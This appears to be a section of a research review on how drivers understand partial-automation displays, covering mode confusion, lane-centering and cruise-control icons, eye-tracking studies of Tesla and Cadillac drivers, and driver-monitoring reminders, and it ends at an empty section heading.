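Ayoub and Zhou suggest that involving drivers in decisions could help calibrate their trust, but participants in their study only rated lane changes and could not refuse them. A car can involve the driver in two main ways. It can wait for the driver's approval, as early Autopilot did by changing lanes only after a tap on the turn signal, or it can announce the maneuver and go ahead unless the driver cancels it.

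Whether a car waits for approval before changing lanes or proceeds unless the driver cancels matters most when the driver isn't paying attention. If approval is required, the car stays in its lane, which is usually safe. If the car proceeds by default, a mistaken lane change can go ahead. Requiring approval loses this advantage once drivers confirm every request out of habit. It also suits only maneuvers that can wait, which rules out braking for a child.

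A preview can also prevent needless cancellations. Ono and colleagues cite Kondo and colleagues (2018), who found that drawing the car's future position on the road made its plan easier to understand and reduced unnecessary interventions. Drivers can still disagree with a plan they understand. In an experiment on steering shared between driver and car, most participants liked seeing the intended trajectory, but seeing it did not significantly reduce conflicts over the wheel.

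Some owners complain that their cars give no notice before a maneuver. Announcing every maneuver would give them that notice, but almost none of the announcements would need a response. If a car announced 30 maneuvers a day and one in 3,000 was a mistake (both numbers are invented), the driver would hear or see about 3,000 announcements over 100 days for each one that needed a response. Few people would still be checking carefully by then. Worse, they may start to wait for an announcement before looking up. Announcing only unusual maneuvers would reduce the repetition, but it wouldn't warn the driver when the car is heading straight for an object it hasn't detected, because the car isn't planning a maneuver.

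A quiet, continuous line avoids this gap without interrupting drivers, but they can stop looking at it. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had 22 people monitor simulated automated driving for 40 minutes and watch for dangerously stopped cars. Their detection rate fell by more than 30% during the session. The drivers in Ono and colleagues' experiment met their one undetected object after about 20 minutes, and the researchers ask whether the markers would still help once drivers were fully used to them.

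## Tests of lane-line and engagement-status displays

A planned path is useful only if the car is going to follow it, so a driver first needs to know whether the car is steering, controlling its speed, doing both or doing neither. Most instrument clusters show this with a few small symbols. Drivers who overlook or misread them can fall into mode confusion, a false belief about which functions are active, suspended or off. This can leave nobody steering the car. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) recounts that researchers were already looking for ways to prevent mode confusion in text editors in the 1980s.

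### The states and their symbols

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with lane centering, which steers. In many cars, lane centering pauses automatically when the camera loses the lane lines and resumes when it detects them again, while cruise control stays on.

The table gives a simplified example of how an instrument cluster might show each state. The wheel icon's colors (green, gray and yellow) follow the 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, as described in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US auto insurers.

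| State | What the car controls | Lane lines | Wheel icon | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | None | None | Everything |
| Available | Nothing | White | White outline | Everything |
| Speed control only | Speed and distance | White | None | Steer and watch the road |
| Speed and steering | Speed, distance and steering | Green | Green | Watch the road, ready to take over |
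| Steering suspended | Speed and distance | Missing | Gray, sometimes after a brief yellow flash | Steer immediately |

Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, reviewed 23 displays from 20 well-known brands. Makers showed an active function in green, blue, white or a mix of green and white. Some drew the gap to the vehicle ahead as a row of blocks or a carpet, and others drew only the vehicle. To show steering, some highlighted the car's own lane, some drew the neighboring lanes as well, and some added a steering wheel. An instrument cluster can also vary line thickness, for example by showing a thin outline while the camera searches for the lane and a thick line once the camera finds it.

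Lane lines on a display often show both that the camera has found the lane and that the car is steering along it. The camera can find a lane while automated steering is off. An instrument cluster that draws the lane in white in that case and in green when the car is steering is accurate both times, but the driver has to notice the color and know what it means. White lines could mean that the car is steering in one model and only that it has found the lane in another.

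The symbol for the vehicle ahead can be just as confusing. In the E-Class it is green when the car has detected a vehicle and gray when it hasn't. Cruise control is still working when this symbol is gray, whereas a gray steering wheel means the car has stopped steering. If the driver sees a truck close ahead while the vehicle symbol is gray, the car may not slow down for it.

Drivers have the least time to react when steering is suspended. If a car traveling at 70 mph with 0.9 meters to spare on each side stops detecting the lane lines at the start of a bend with a 1,000-meter radius and continues straight, it will cross the line in about 1.4 seconds. Teoh (2019), in *Driving Automation Research Program*, reports that lane centering often had trouble in IIHS's road tests with curves, hills, and places where lanes began or ended.

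Some systems also have a lockout state, in which the automation switches off and will not restart because the driver has ignored its warnings. In an IIHS survey covered by Torque News, about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had switched off while they were driving and would not reactivate.

### What people understood from a Mercedes display

IIHS tested whether people can read these symbols on a production car. It announced the results in June 2019, and Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues published the full experiment in 2020 in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*. Eighty people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of the E-Class, showing the road and the instrument cluster. Half saw a simple cluster layout and half saw a complex one. Half of the participants first received a brief orientation explaining the icons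 for the two functions.

After each video, participants said what adaptive cruise control and lane centering had been doing. If a function had been inactive, they had to explain why.

| Situation in the video | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead | Almost everyone understood | Almost everyone understood |
| Cruise control had not yet detected the vehicle ahead | Most struggled | Most struggled |
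| Lane centering was temporarily inactive | Most struggled | Many recognized it |
| The reason lane centering was inactive | Fewer understood it | More understood it, but many still couldn't explain it |

The result for the undetected vehicle matters most for driving displays in general, because it comes close to testing whether people can recognize a miss. The vehicle was still out of sensor range, so nothing had malfunctioned, but the display looks much the same when a hill or a curve hides a vehicle from the radar. Teoh wrote in a slide title that "ACC limitations were poorly recognized." Most participants could not work out what was happening, even though they had no car to control and knew that questions were coming, and the training didn't help.

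When the car loses the lane lines, the wheel icon visibly changes from green to gray and may flash yellow. The vehicle icon, however, stays gray until the car detects a vehicle, so a missed vehicle looks the same as an empty road. Drivers see that gray icon constantly and rarely need to act on it. They may also take gray to mean that cruise control is off, which is roughly what it means on the wheel icon beside it.

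According to Mueller and colleagues, people understood persistent statuses better than changes that may require action, and training helped them understand notifications of such changes. The undetected vehicle doesn't fit this summary well, because it can also require the driver to brake, yet training made no difference in that case.

The experiment found no difference between the two layouts in how well people recognized any of the cruise-control states, but with 40 people per layout, it could have missed a modest one. Layout and training affected which parts of the display people used, and those who relied on the correct icons gave more accurate answers. This suggests that people made some errors because they didn't know where to look, although those who used the correct icons may already have understood the system better.

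A video test can't measure whether a driver would have noticed the gray wheel in time to steer. Participants who had just heard the icons explained also had an advantage over an owner who heard an explanation at the dealership two years ago. Drivers are therefore likely to understand the icons less well in traffic than in this test, except perhaps owners who have learned them through daily use.

### Mode confusion on the road

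Early Tesla owners and test drivers provided the first detailed observations in traffic. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analyzed videos of 12 people aged 20 to 49, who each drove a Tesla Model S on English roads and motorways for about 40 minutes (*Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*). All had used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance before. The researchers explained the controls and the images on the display, and a safety driver sat in the passenger seat.

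The researchers counted five cases of mode confusion, involving four of the 12 drivers. In all five, the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off. The causes were failed attempts to turn it on, small steering movements that turned it off without the driver noticing, and misunderstandings of the display.

One driver tried to start Autopilot with the control stalk and let go of the wheel, although the instrument cluster showed that the car was still in manual mode. The driver noticed the mistake after looking at the cluster more closely and took hold of the wheel again. Another driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would take a motorway exit and kept both hands hovering near the wheel, but touched it slightly and switched Autopilot off without noticing. When the car didn't take the exit, the driver took the wheel and told the others in the car not to worry, still unaware that nobody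 had been steering.

In both cases the display was correct, but the driver had not looked at it or had not taken it in, partly because it was easy to overlook. Banks and colleagues point out that automation may free drivers to watch the traffic, but that drivers who look inside the car less also know less about what the car is doing.

Messages about holding the wheel had mixed success. At the time, Tesla showed one after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel and added a tone 15 seconds later. At 70 mph, a car travels about 470 meters in those 15 seconds. Eleven drivers triggered a total of 20 messages, and seven of those escalated to the tone. One driver missed the message, was confused by the tone, and put both hands back on the wheel only after the safety driver intervened, 77 seconds after letting go. Banks and colleagues conclude that the visual message alone was not noticeable enough.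 The seven escalations support this, but drivers probably saw most of the messages within 15 seconds, since the other 13 did not escalate.

Five confusions in about eight hours of driving is a high rate, but it can't be applied to owners. The researchers were studying handovers, so they repeatedly asked drivers to give up control and take it back, which gave them more chances to make errors. The drivers were also new to the car. On the other hand, the researchers counted a confusion when a driver said something that didn't match the actual mode, so they may have missed drivers who were wrong but said nothing.

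Experience doesn't reliably prevent mode confusion. Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness underlies much of this research, kept a record of six months of driving her own Tesla Model S, published in 2017. Mode confusion was her most frequent problem, according to *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Dutch research organization TNO. The lever for cruise control and steering was directly below the turn-signal lever. Several times, she meant to signal a lane change but the car sped up instead, and she had to intervene.

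The cause there was the position of a lever. A display could have shown the new set speed, but only after the car had begun to accelerate. Endsley's record covers one driver and one car. She was unusually alert to such errors, so she probably noticed more of them than most owners would. Her record still shows that an expert with months of practice can choose the wrong mode.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues also describe a study by Wilson and colleagues (2020), in which people driving a Model S believed the car was steering when it was only controlling speed, or doing nothing. They usually discovered the mistake when a researcher told them or the car did something unexpected, and rarely from the display. A 51-year-old man noticed he was having to steer, and only then saw that "the dash didn't have the large blue icon" for Autopilot.

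One driver felt with his hands that something might be wrong and used the display to confirm it. Another, who had let go of the wheel too early, also checked the cluster to find out what was wrong. Engagement symbols seem to work reasonably well for drivers who already suspect a problem, but poorly for alerting those who don't. None of the confusions in these road studies led to a dangerous situation, though most of the drivers had someone beside them watching for trouble.

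### Changing the graphics, adding words

Kim and colleagues tested whether a better instrument cluster could prevent such misunderstandings. They used their review to design three ways of drawing the vehicle ahead, five ways of showing lane centering, and three ways of telling drivers to hold the wheel, which combined to make 45 displays. They then surveyed 1,080 people online from the UK, the United States and Germany, all of whom had driven cars with both functions. Each person saw one display and said who was controlling speed and steering, and whether they had to keep their hands on the wheel.

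The drawings of lanes and vehicles had no significant effect on answers about control, and people disagreed widely whichever version they saw. More than 18% thought the driver was doing all of the steering, and about 16% thought the car was. Some of this disagreement may come from differences between cars rather than from the drawings. Many lane-centering systems share the steering with the driver, so "both jointly" could be correct for one car and wrong for another.

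The instruction about hands did have an effect.

| Instruction on the display | People who knew they had to hold the wheel |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Icon of hands on a wheel | 87.8% |
| The same icon with "Keep hands on steering wheel" | About 94% |

Adding both the icon and the words cut wrong and unsure answers by about two-thirds. The icon alone raised correct answers by only about five percentage points, a borderline statistically significant difference with roughly 340 people per version. People who saw the words were also more likely to say the driver was fully in control of the steering.

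Even the lowest of these figures probably overestimates how many ordinary drivers would answer correctly. The survey's introduction had told respondents that drivers using such a system must keep both hands on the wheel, and the median respondent finished in under five minutes. Even so, when the display carried no reminder, about one in six answered incorrectly or didn't know.

Steering-wheel icons can be ambiguous because cars use them for more than one purpose. Some symbols for active steering include hands and others don't, so a driver may take a wheel without hands as permission to let go. Kim and colleagues found that trust fell when a display combined one wheel icon meaning "the car is steering" with another meaning "hold the wheel." They saw this in only one of 45 combinations, so it is plausible but weak evidence that conflicting icons reduce trust. None of the three display elements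 affected trust on its own.

Drivers may stop noticing a permanent reminder, as they do other fixed labels, and a test with one still image can't detect this. Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommend displaying the hands-on requirement continuously, because current cars mostly show it as a pop-up after the driver has already let go of the wheel. In another experiment, people whose display used words to explain the driver's role more fully gave significantly more correct answers about their responsibilities and what they were allowed to do.

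IIHS suggested sounds, clearer visual signals and an orientation at the dealership as remedies, though it acknowledged that drivers often find sounds annoying. Its experiment tested only one of these, an orientation. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display also show what the system does in its current mode and what will make it switch to another. Very few instrument clusters show what will cause a switch. A notice such as "Steering pauses if lane lines end" would tell the driver why steering pauses, which even trained participants in the IIHS experiment often couldn't explain.

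Banks and colleagues doubt that better displays are enough. They argue that people are so poor at prolonged monitoring that carmakers should either leave steering or speed to the driver or remove the driver from the task entirely. Twelve short drives are weak evidence for abandoning partial automation, and their argument rests mostly on older vigilance research. But they are right that clearer symbols will do little if drivers don't look at the instrument cluster.

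### Hands-free driving and cars with several levels

A system's name can affect whether drivers think they can take their hands off the wheel, even before they see a display. In a second IIHS study, more than 2,000 drivers judged what would be safe to do while using five systems, knowing only their names. According to Teoh's presentation, 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot," compared with 27% for "Super Cruise." At the time, Super Cruise was the only one of the five that monitored the driver's gaze instead of requiring hands on the wheel. Drivers who relied on the names would therefore have been too willing to let go of the wheel with Tesla's Autopilot and more cautious than necessary with Cadillac's Super Cruise.

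Hands-free driving makes the display more important. The man in Wilson's study noticed his mistake because he could feel himself steering. A driver with both hands in their lap cannot feel this and may not know that the system has stopped steering until the car drifts. VDA, the German automotive industry association, published a study of hands-off partial automation that lists mode confusion among the concerns to examine, along with the time needed to return a hand to the wheel. The particular worry is that drivers may lose track of both their own role and the system's limits.

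Drivers can make more kinds of mistakes about the active mode when a car offers several levels of automation. Novakazi (2025) cites repeated findings that drivers of such cars are often unsure which mode is active. Novakazi also describes drivers believing that a level is off when it is on, the reverse of the error that Banks and colleagues saw. This can be dangerous too, for instance if the car's acceleration surprises the driver. Kim and colleagues describe an on-road study in which the car went from conditional to partial automation. Some drivers took their hands off the wheel afterwards, even though they knew they had to hold it. A correct answer in a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of safe behavior.

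Van der Ploeg and colleagues divide the causes of mode confusion into misperceiving what the system is doing, not knowing how it works, and not understanding the risk. A status icon mainly addresses misperception. They developed their method for the Dutch authorities that approve new cars, who would use it, along with the car's manual, to look for likely confusions in a finished vehicle. They caution that no single measure captures mode confusion, because a slow response could also come from distraction or a heavy workload.

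### A detailed scene with nothing engaged

The symbols described above cover a small part of the screen. The rest may show lanes, cars and pedestrians in much the same way whether the car or the driver is in control. Teslarati's reviewer, for example, used Reality View while manually driving out of a parking space. A driver who sees a cyclist drawn accurately beside the car may conclude that the car will avoid the cyclist, when it is only showing what it has detected.

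The conclusion has some basis, because automatic emergency braking often remains active in manual driving and may respond to the same cyclist. But emergency braking acts only at the last moment, if at all, and doesn't keep the car in its lane. A display that shows more of the surroundings gives the driver more evidence that the sensors are working, but that evidence doesn't indicate whether the driver or the car is steering.

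No experiment described here tests whether a rich scene makes drivers more likely to think the automation is on when it is off. The Tesla drivers who let go of the wheel too early had a display that drew the surroundings, but nobody drove the same car with a plain one. In the IIHS experiment, the complex layout did no measurable harm, although the E-Class cluster was sparse compared with a full street scene. Kim and colleagues showed only active automation, so they could not measure how often people would make this mistake.

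To test directly whether a detailed scene contributes to mode confusion, researchers could show people the same street in four versions, with a detailed scene or only a status symbol, and with the automation on or off. They would then check whether more people say the car is steering when it isn't if they see the detailed scene. The test would work best in a moving simulator, with participants free to let go of the wheel, because people who are asked about the mode will look for the symbol that gives the answer.

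Designers could make the whole scene depend on the mode, for instance by drawing it in gray until the automation takes over, so that drivers could notice the change without searching for an icon. But gray graphics might suggest that the sensors have failed, and they would make the scene less useful to someone parking manually. The steering-wheel light bar in General Motors' cars avoids that conflict by showing whether the automation is in control separately from any picture of the road. Tesla made its visual alerts more prominent after the 2023 Autopilot recall, but a larger alert helps only if the car issues one. A driver who wrongly believes that Autopilot is on may get no alert, because a car in manual mode is working as intended.

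## Eye-tracking on the road and drivers' looks at the screen

A status symbol, or a pedestrian missing from the display, can warn drivers only if they look at the display, and each look takes their eyes off the road.

### Three ways to measure looking away

A glance lasts from the moment the eyes reach an area, such as the instrument cluster, until they leave it. It contains one or more fixations, brief pauses in which the eyes take in detail. Some researchers film the driver's face and label the direction of gaze frame by frame. Others use special glasses or a camera to track gaze automatically. Morando, Victor and Dozza write in *A reference model for driver attention in automation* that technical limits long kept unobtrusive eye trackers out of studies in everyday traffic. They analyze data from a tracker that worked reliably there.

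Three measures are common.

- The share of time off the road is the fraction of driving time that the driver spends looking anywhere except the road ahead.
- The mean glance length is the average duration of a look at one area.
- The share of glances over two seconds picks out long looks that an average can hide. Nine looks of half a second and one of 5.5 seconds average only one second.

Suppose one driver looks away 12 times a minute for one second each time, and another looks away three times a minute for four seconds. Both have their eyes off the road 20% of the time. If a pedestrian steps out and the driver must see them within 1.5 seconds, the first driver always looks back in time. The second looks back too late if the pedestrian steps out in the first 2.5 seconds of a look away. That is 7.5 seconds of every minute, or a one-in-eight chance.

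The two-second criterion comes largely from the 100-Car Study, which recorded American drivers in everyday traffic in the early 2000s. Looking away for more than two seconds in total within a six-second period was associated with about twice the usual risk of a crash or near-crash. In its 2013 guidelines for in-car devices, NHTSA recommended that no more than 15% of a driver's glances away from the road during a task last longer than two seconds. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car travels 60 meters in two seconds.

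These figures come from manual driving. Partial automation may brake for a hazard while the driver is looking away, so a long look is often less dangerous than the criterion implies, but it is just as dangerous when the car fails to detect the hazard.

### Glances around Autopilot

The best-known road data come from MIT. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analyzed 290 cases of drivers switching off Autopilot on a highway when there was no emergency. According to Electrek, the data came from a long-running project that had recorded Model S and Model X owners over nearly 500,000 miles.

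Drivers' off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving. The most frequent and longest were glances at the center stack or down toward the lap, which the researchers classed as unrelated to driving. Of these, 22% exceeded two seconds. Driving-related glances away from the road became less frequent. Drivers didn't take longer looks at the road to make up for the time they spent looking away.

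Some headline writers took this to mean that every Tesla owner stops paying attention with Autopilot on. CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) objected that the glance pattern does not necessarily mean drivers are inattentive. The comparison may also exaggerate Autopilot's effect, because it compares the time before a driver took over with the time just after. A driver who has just taken over, perhaps to change lanes or leave the highway, may watch the road more closely than usual.

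These two models show the driving visualization behind the steering wheel, so drivers weren't looking at it during their long glances at the center stack. They were presumably looking at maps, music, menus or phones. The study provides good evidence that drivers look at other things for longer when using partial automation, but almost no evidence about how they use the driving display. The driving-related category probably includes the instrument cluster, which suggests that owners weren't checking the cluster much more often to supervise Autopilot. But the category probably includes the mirrors too, so a drop in mirror checks could hide a rise in looks at the cluster.

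*The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, an earlier study by Gaspar and Carney, found a similar pattern in a smaller group. Ten people commuted in a Model S for a week on a busy interstate, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. The researchers coded glances by hand from video of the driver. With Autopilot on, single glances away from the road were longer, and so was the longest total time spent looking away within a cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that drivers may be more willing to take unusually long "outlier" glances with automation. Because these glances are rare, they barely change the average, but they account for much of the danger. In this car, too, the driving display shared the instrument cluster with the speedometer, and video of a driver's face can't show which of the two they were reading.

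### Which studies can isolate the picture

Cars combine several kinds of information on one screen, so recording that a driver looked at the screen isn't enough to show which information they looked at. This problem is greatest in Tesla's Model 3, where the center touchscreen is the only visual display in the cabin. It shows speed, the driving visualization, Autopilot's messages, navigation and entertainment side by side. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied this car for IIHS and MIT in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024).

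In the study, 14 people with no experience of partial automation each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. Annotators labeled glances, hand positions and other activities around 3,858 reminders to pay attention, from 1,233 trips. As the month went on, drivers responded faster to the reminders, so fewer escalated. But drivers also spent more time looking off the road and doing other things, and triggered more first-stage reminders. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the system issued a reminder.

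The reminder gave drivers another reason to look at the screen. Its first stage was silent and consisted of a small gray icon, a line of text and a blue flashing light at the top of the display. Drivers who wanted to catch it before the first tone had to keep checking the screen. Some of their looks may have been checks for the next reminder rather than looks at the picture of the surroundings, which was only a few centimeters away.

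In another month-long study, 14 drivers from the Boston area each used a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise. Over 5,514 miles, the system disengaged on its own 265 times, and researchers analyzed 187 of these disengagements. In the ten seconds before a disengagement, 80% of drivers' looks were at the road, 8% at the center stack or their lap, and 6% at the instrument cluster. In the ten seconds after, looks at the road fell to 69% and looks at the center stack to 3%, while looks at the instrument cluster rose to 24%.

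Those extra looks at the cluster were clearly related to driving, since drivers dropped other activities and apparently tried to find out what had happened. In most cases, though, the car had stopped centering itself in the lane or was about to, and drivers looked at the road less for almost six seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels about 170 meters in that time. Super Cruise reduces the danger by continuing to center the car until the driver steers. The coding counted looks at the cluster and the steering wheel together, so drivers may have been looking at the light bar on the wheel rather than the cluster.

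| Study | Cars and drivers | Can it isolate looks at the driving display? |
|---|---|---|
| Morando and colleagues, 2021 | Model S and Model X owners, 290 disengagements | No. The display was in the cluster, and the main result concerns the center stack and lap |
| Gaspar and Carney | Model S, 10 drivers, one week | No. The display shared the cluster with the speedometer |
| Super Cruise study | Cadillac CT6, 14 drivers, one month each | No. The coding combined the cluster with the steering wheel |
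| Mueller and colleagues, 2024 | Model 3, 14 drivers, one month each | No. One screen shows everything |

Researchers could tell these looks apart without a more precise eye tracker by matching them with the car's record of what was on the screen and what the driver touched. If a look ends with a tap on a playlist, the driver was probably not checking whether the display had missed a pedestrian. In one real-world dataset of more than 10,000 sequences of touchscreen use, drivers were more likely to take up other tasks during partially automated driving. Looks without a touch are harder to classify, and these are the ones in which the driver may be supervising the automation.

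### A picture of the road, tested on the road

Comparing displays shows how they affect where drivers look more directly than watching drivers use a single one. *Impact of interface design on drivers’ behavior in partially automated cars* (2021), by Monsaingeon and colleagues, compared two interfaces in a partially automated car in real traffic. One showed the road scene from an outside viewpoint, much as an object-model display does, and conveyed information through more than one sense. The other was a more traditional visual display. The researchers tracked drivers' eyes, timed their answers to questions during the drive, and transcribed what they said.

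The outside view helped drivers understand how the system worked, but it was also more visually distracting, and drivers experienced mode confusion with both interfaces. These results partly support both sides, since people can learn from a picture of the surroundings but spend more time looking away from the road when they have one.

Drivers answered questions about speed faster with the outside view, although they also looked at the speedometer more often and for longer. This doesn't show that they would notice sooner if a pedestrian were missing from the display, because a number is much easier to check than a street scene. The interface with the outside view also had other changes, including the use of several senses. Either the view or these changes could have improved drivers' understanding, so Monsaingeon and colleagues recommend multimodal interfaces in general but call for longer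 studies of sound.

### What drivers consult after a few days

In a simulator, researchers can place each piece of information in its own area and count how often drivers look at it. Ulahannan, Jennings and colleagues (2020) did this in *Designing an Adaptive Interface*, using nine animated icons on a tablet beside the steering wheel. The icon closest to a driving display was the Hazard Scanner, which showed the curve of the road, the car's perceived path and nearby hazards.

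Seventeen people took part on five consecutive days. They had one 13-minute automated drive on the first day and two on each of the others, always on the same route, as if commuting. The researchers told them to be ready to take over, but the participants never had to.

| Average fixations per person | Earlier day | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard Scanner | 16.4 (day 2) | 2.9 |
| Navigation | 9.2 (day 3) | 1.8 |
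| Text explaining the car's action | 3.2 (day 3) | 11.7 |
| Symbol showing that automation is on | 1.1 (day 1) | 6.4 |

All four changes were statistically significant. The share of time people spent looking at the whole tablet fell from 2.87% to 1.75%, but this change was not significant. Ulahannan and colleagues conclude that drivers gradually lose interest in what the car will do next and settle for confirmation that it is working.

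The drop for the Hazard Scanner supports this well, because days 2 and 5 both had two drives. The evidence about the other items is less clear, because the counts are daily totals and the first day had only one drive. The researchers classed the explanatory text as having no overall change, but fixations on it averaged 13.8 on the first day, more than twice the rate per drive on day 5.

On day 5, drivers fixated on the Hazard Scanner three times in 26 minutes, for about one second in total, judging by the average length of a fixation. If the car missed a pedestrian, who was therefore absent from the screen for three seconds, drivers looking at random moments would have about a 0.6% chance of looking during that time. With the 16 fixations recorded on day 2, the chance would be about 3%. Real drivers presumably have better odds because they look more often when traffic is complicated, but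 very few of these looks could have caught an error.

A second experiment, reported in *Using Glance Behaviour to Inform the Design of Adaptive HMI* (Ulahannan, Thompson and colleagues, 2021), gave a different result. Over three days, 27 people took nine drives of five to ten minutes with the same types of information. Three of the drives included a warning or a handover to the driver. Fixations on the Hazard Scanner averaged 12.3 per drive on the first day and 10.6 on the third, which was not a significant drop. People spent 3.45% of their time looking at the tablet.

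The researchers suggest that drivers keep looking at the picture when warnings and handovers occur. That would be encouraging for supervision, but the studies differ in other ways. The second study ended on day 3, so it could have missed a decline that takes a week to develop. It also counted fixations as short as 60 milliseconds, while the minimum in the first study was 200, so the totals are not comparable. In an unrelated simulator study of 52 people, gaze followed a learning curve as participants practiced switching between levels of automation, which suggests that some decline in looking occurs because people learn to read a display faster.

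Events changed what drivers looked at. When the second simulator told drivers to prepare to take over in two minutes, fixations on the explanatory text rose from 2.4 to 22 per minute, while looks at the Hazard Scanner did not change significantly. Drivers evidently read the text, rather than searching the picture, to find out why they were needed. After taking over, they looked at the Hazard Scanner at most about half as often, presumably because they now had to steer.

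*The interface challenge for partially automated vehicles* relates trust and workload to the information that 44 people used over three or five sessions. It almost certainly covers the same people as the other two studies, since their 17 and 27 participants add up to 44, so it isn't a third independent test.

### Supervision or distraction

Looking at the driving display can be part of supervising the car. For example, a driver who sees a cyclist ahead can check that the display shows one, then look back at the road. A driver who watches only the road can't tell whether the car has detected the cyclist until it slows down or fails to.

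Looking at the screen can also replace watching the road. A driver who sees cars moving smoothly across the display may feel they are watching traffic. But the screen doesn't show a pedestrian the car has failed to detect, so a driver relying on it could miss someone who is visible through the windshield.

Glance counts alone don't show whether a driver is checking the automation or looking at the screen out of boredom or curiosity. Checking takes at least two looks, one at the display and one at the corresponding part of the street. A driver can usually do this quickly, and it is most useful near crossings, parked cars and people. Bored or curious looks are more likely on quiet roads. The order of glances is therefore more informative than their total, but the MIT and Iowa results mainly describe how long looks last and how often they occur.

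Researchers also can't safely assume that people take in whatever they look at. Ulahannan and colleagues acknowledge this "eye-mind" assumption in their own analysis. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi tested it more directly in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*. Their participants wore an eye tracker while driving a simulator manually or supervising partial automation, then took a surprise two-choice test of what they had processed from the driving scene. Researchers could test drivers on the display in the same way, for example by asking whether it had shown the woman with the stroller.

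To decide between the two interpretations, researchers need to link drivers' glances to whether they notice staged failures. They could randomly assign drivers to a car with a driving display or one with only a status symbol, let them get used to it for several days, and then have the car fail to detect a pedestrian without warning. The table shows what each interpretation predicts.

| What researchers would record | If looks at the display are supervision | If they replace watching the road |
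|---|---|---|
| When drivers look | More often near crossings and road users | More often on quiet stretches |
| The next glance after the display | To the matching place on the road | To the map or phone, or a long stay on the picture |
| Braking for a pedestrian missing from the display | Earlier than with only a status symbol | Later |

Random assignment matters because attentive people may both check the display more and catch more failures. Without it, researchers could mistake the effect of attentiveness for an effect of the display. The experiment should also include a failure in which the display correctly shows a pedestrian but the car doesn't brake. If drivers with the display react more slowly to that failure than drivers with only a status symbol, the display has falsely reassured them.

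It should also record drivers who never look at the display before the failure, since Ulahannan and colleagues' first experiment suggests that there may be many of them after a week. A display that few drivers look at can do little to help them supervise the automation or to distract them.

### Where the screen is

A driver looking at a screen can still see some movement on the road, but less of it the farther the screen is from the line of sight to the road ahead. Suppose a display is 75 centimeters ahead of the driver's eyes and 25 centimeters below that line. If it is directly behind the steering wheel, it is about 18 degrees from the road ahead. If it is also 30 centimeters to the side, as the picture on a center screen might be, the angle is about 27 degrees. Brake lights or a pedestrian stepping out are harder to notice at the larger angle.

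An instrument cluster also keeps the picture apart from maps and entertainment, so a driver who looks at it is less likely to go on to look at a playlist. A center screen has room for a larger picture, which drivers may read faster. None of the road studies tested the same picture in both positions, so it is unknown how much the position matters. Comparing MIT's Model S and Model 3 drivers wouldn't isolate the effect of position, because the Model S drivers owned their cars and the Model 3 drivers had just been lent theirs for a month.

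A head-up display, which projects graphics onto the windshield, almost removes the angle between the road and the display. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) compares where people looked in the same driving scene with four displays meant to keep them ready to take over from conditional automation. A heat map can't distinguish a look at a truck from a look at a graphic on top of it. Head-up displays therefore reduce measured eyes-off-road time partly because looks at the graphics are counted as looks at the road.

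### How monitoring systems treat a look at the screen

Carmakers also have to decide whether a look at the driving display counts as attention. In the Model 3 study, Autopilot didn't track where drivers looked. It inferred attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel and didn't yet use the cabin camera. Drivers could satisfy the system by nudging the wheel now and then while staring at the screen, but they got a reminder if they kept their hands still, even if they were watching the road. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that drivers trained to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do just that.

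Cars with a camera can follow the driver's head or eyes and remind the driver to look back at the road. Mueller and colleagues note that no such system can determine what a driver is thinking. A camera that checks only whether the eyes are on the road can't distinguish a driver comparing the display with a crossing from one choosing a song on the same screen. The published studies don't establish how long each maker lets drivers look at the driving display before a warning, and carmakers don't disclose the details of how their reminders adapt to the situation.

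If the camera counts the display as off the road, the car will warn drivers for studying a picture that its maker put there for them. If the camera exempts the display, drivers can watch it for as long as they like and miss anything the car has missed. A time limit on each look would allow a quick comparison with the road and still trigger a warning when a driver stares. Drivers might learn to stay just under the limit, as the Model 3 drivers did with the steering reminders, but looking back at the road every second would be a much safer habit than nudging the wheel.

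## Interviews and surveys with owners

In interviews, drivers can explain why they looked at the screen, which an eye tracker can't record. The main source of such explanations is *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which describes 103 interviews with Tesla users. The interviews took place over Zoom between February and June 2022 and lasted 78 minutes on average.

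The researchers recruited people through Tesla groups on sites such as Reddit, Discord and Facebook. The interviewees were 43 years old on average, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Most (82%) had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, and the rest had only Autopilot. On average, they had used Autopilot for 27 months and FSD Beta for eight. Tesla chose who received FSD Beta, starting with people such as presidents of owners' clubs and later adding drivers with high safety scores.

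The interview had 35 questions about experience, safety, trust, and where people kept their eyes, hands and feet. None was about the driving display, so owners talked about it only if they brought it up themselves. They may have looked at it every day without mentioning it.

### Relaxed with Autopilot, tense with FSD Beta

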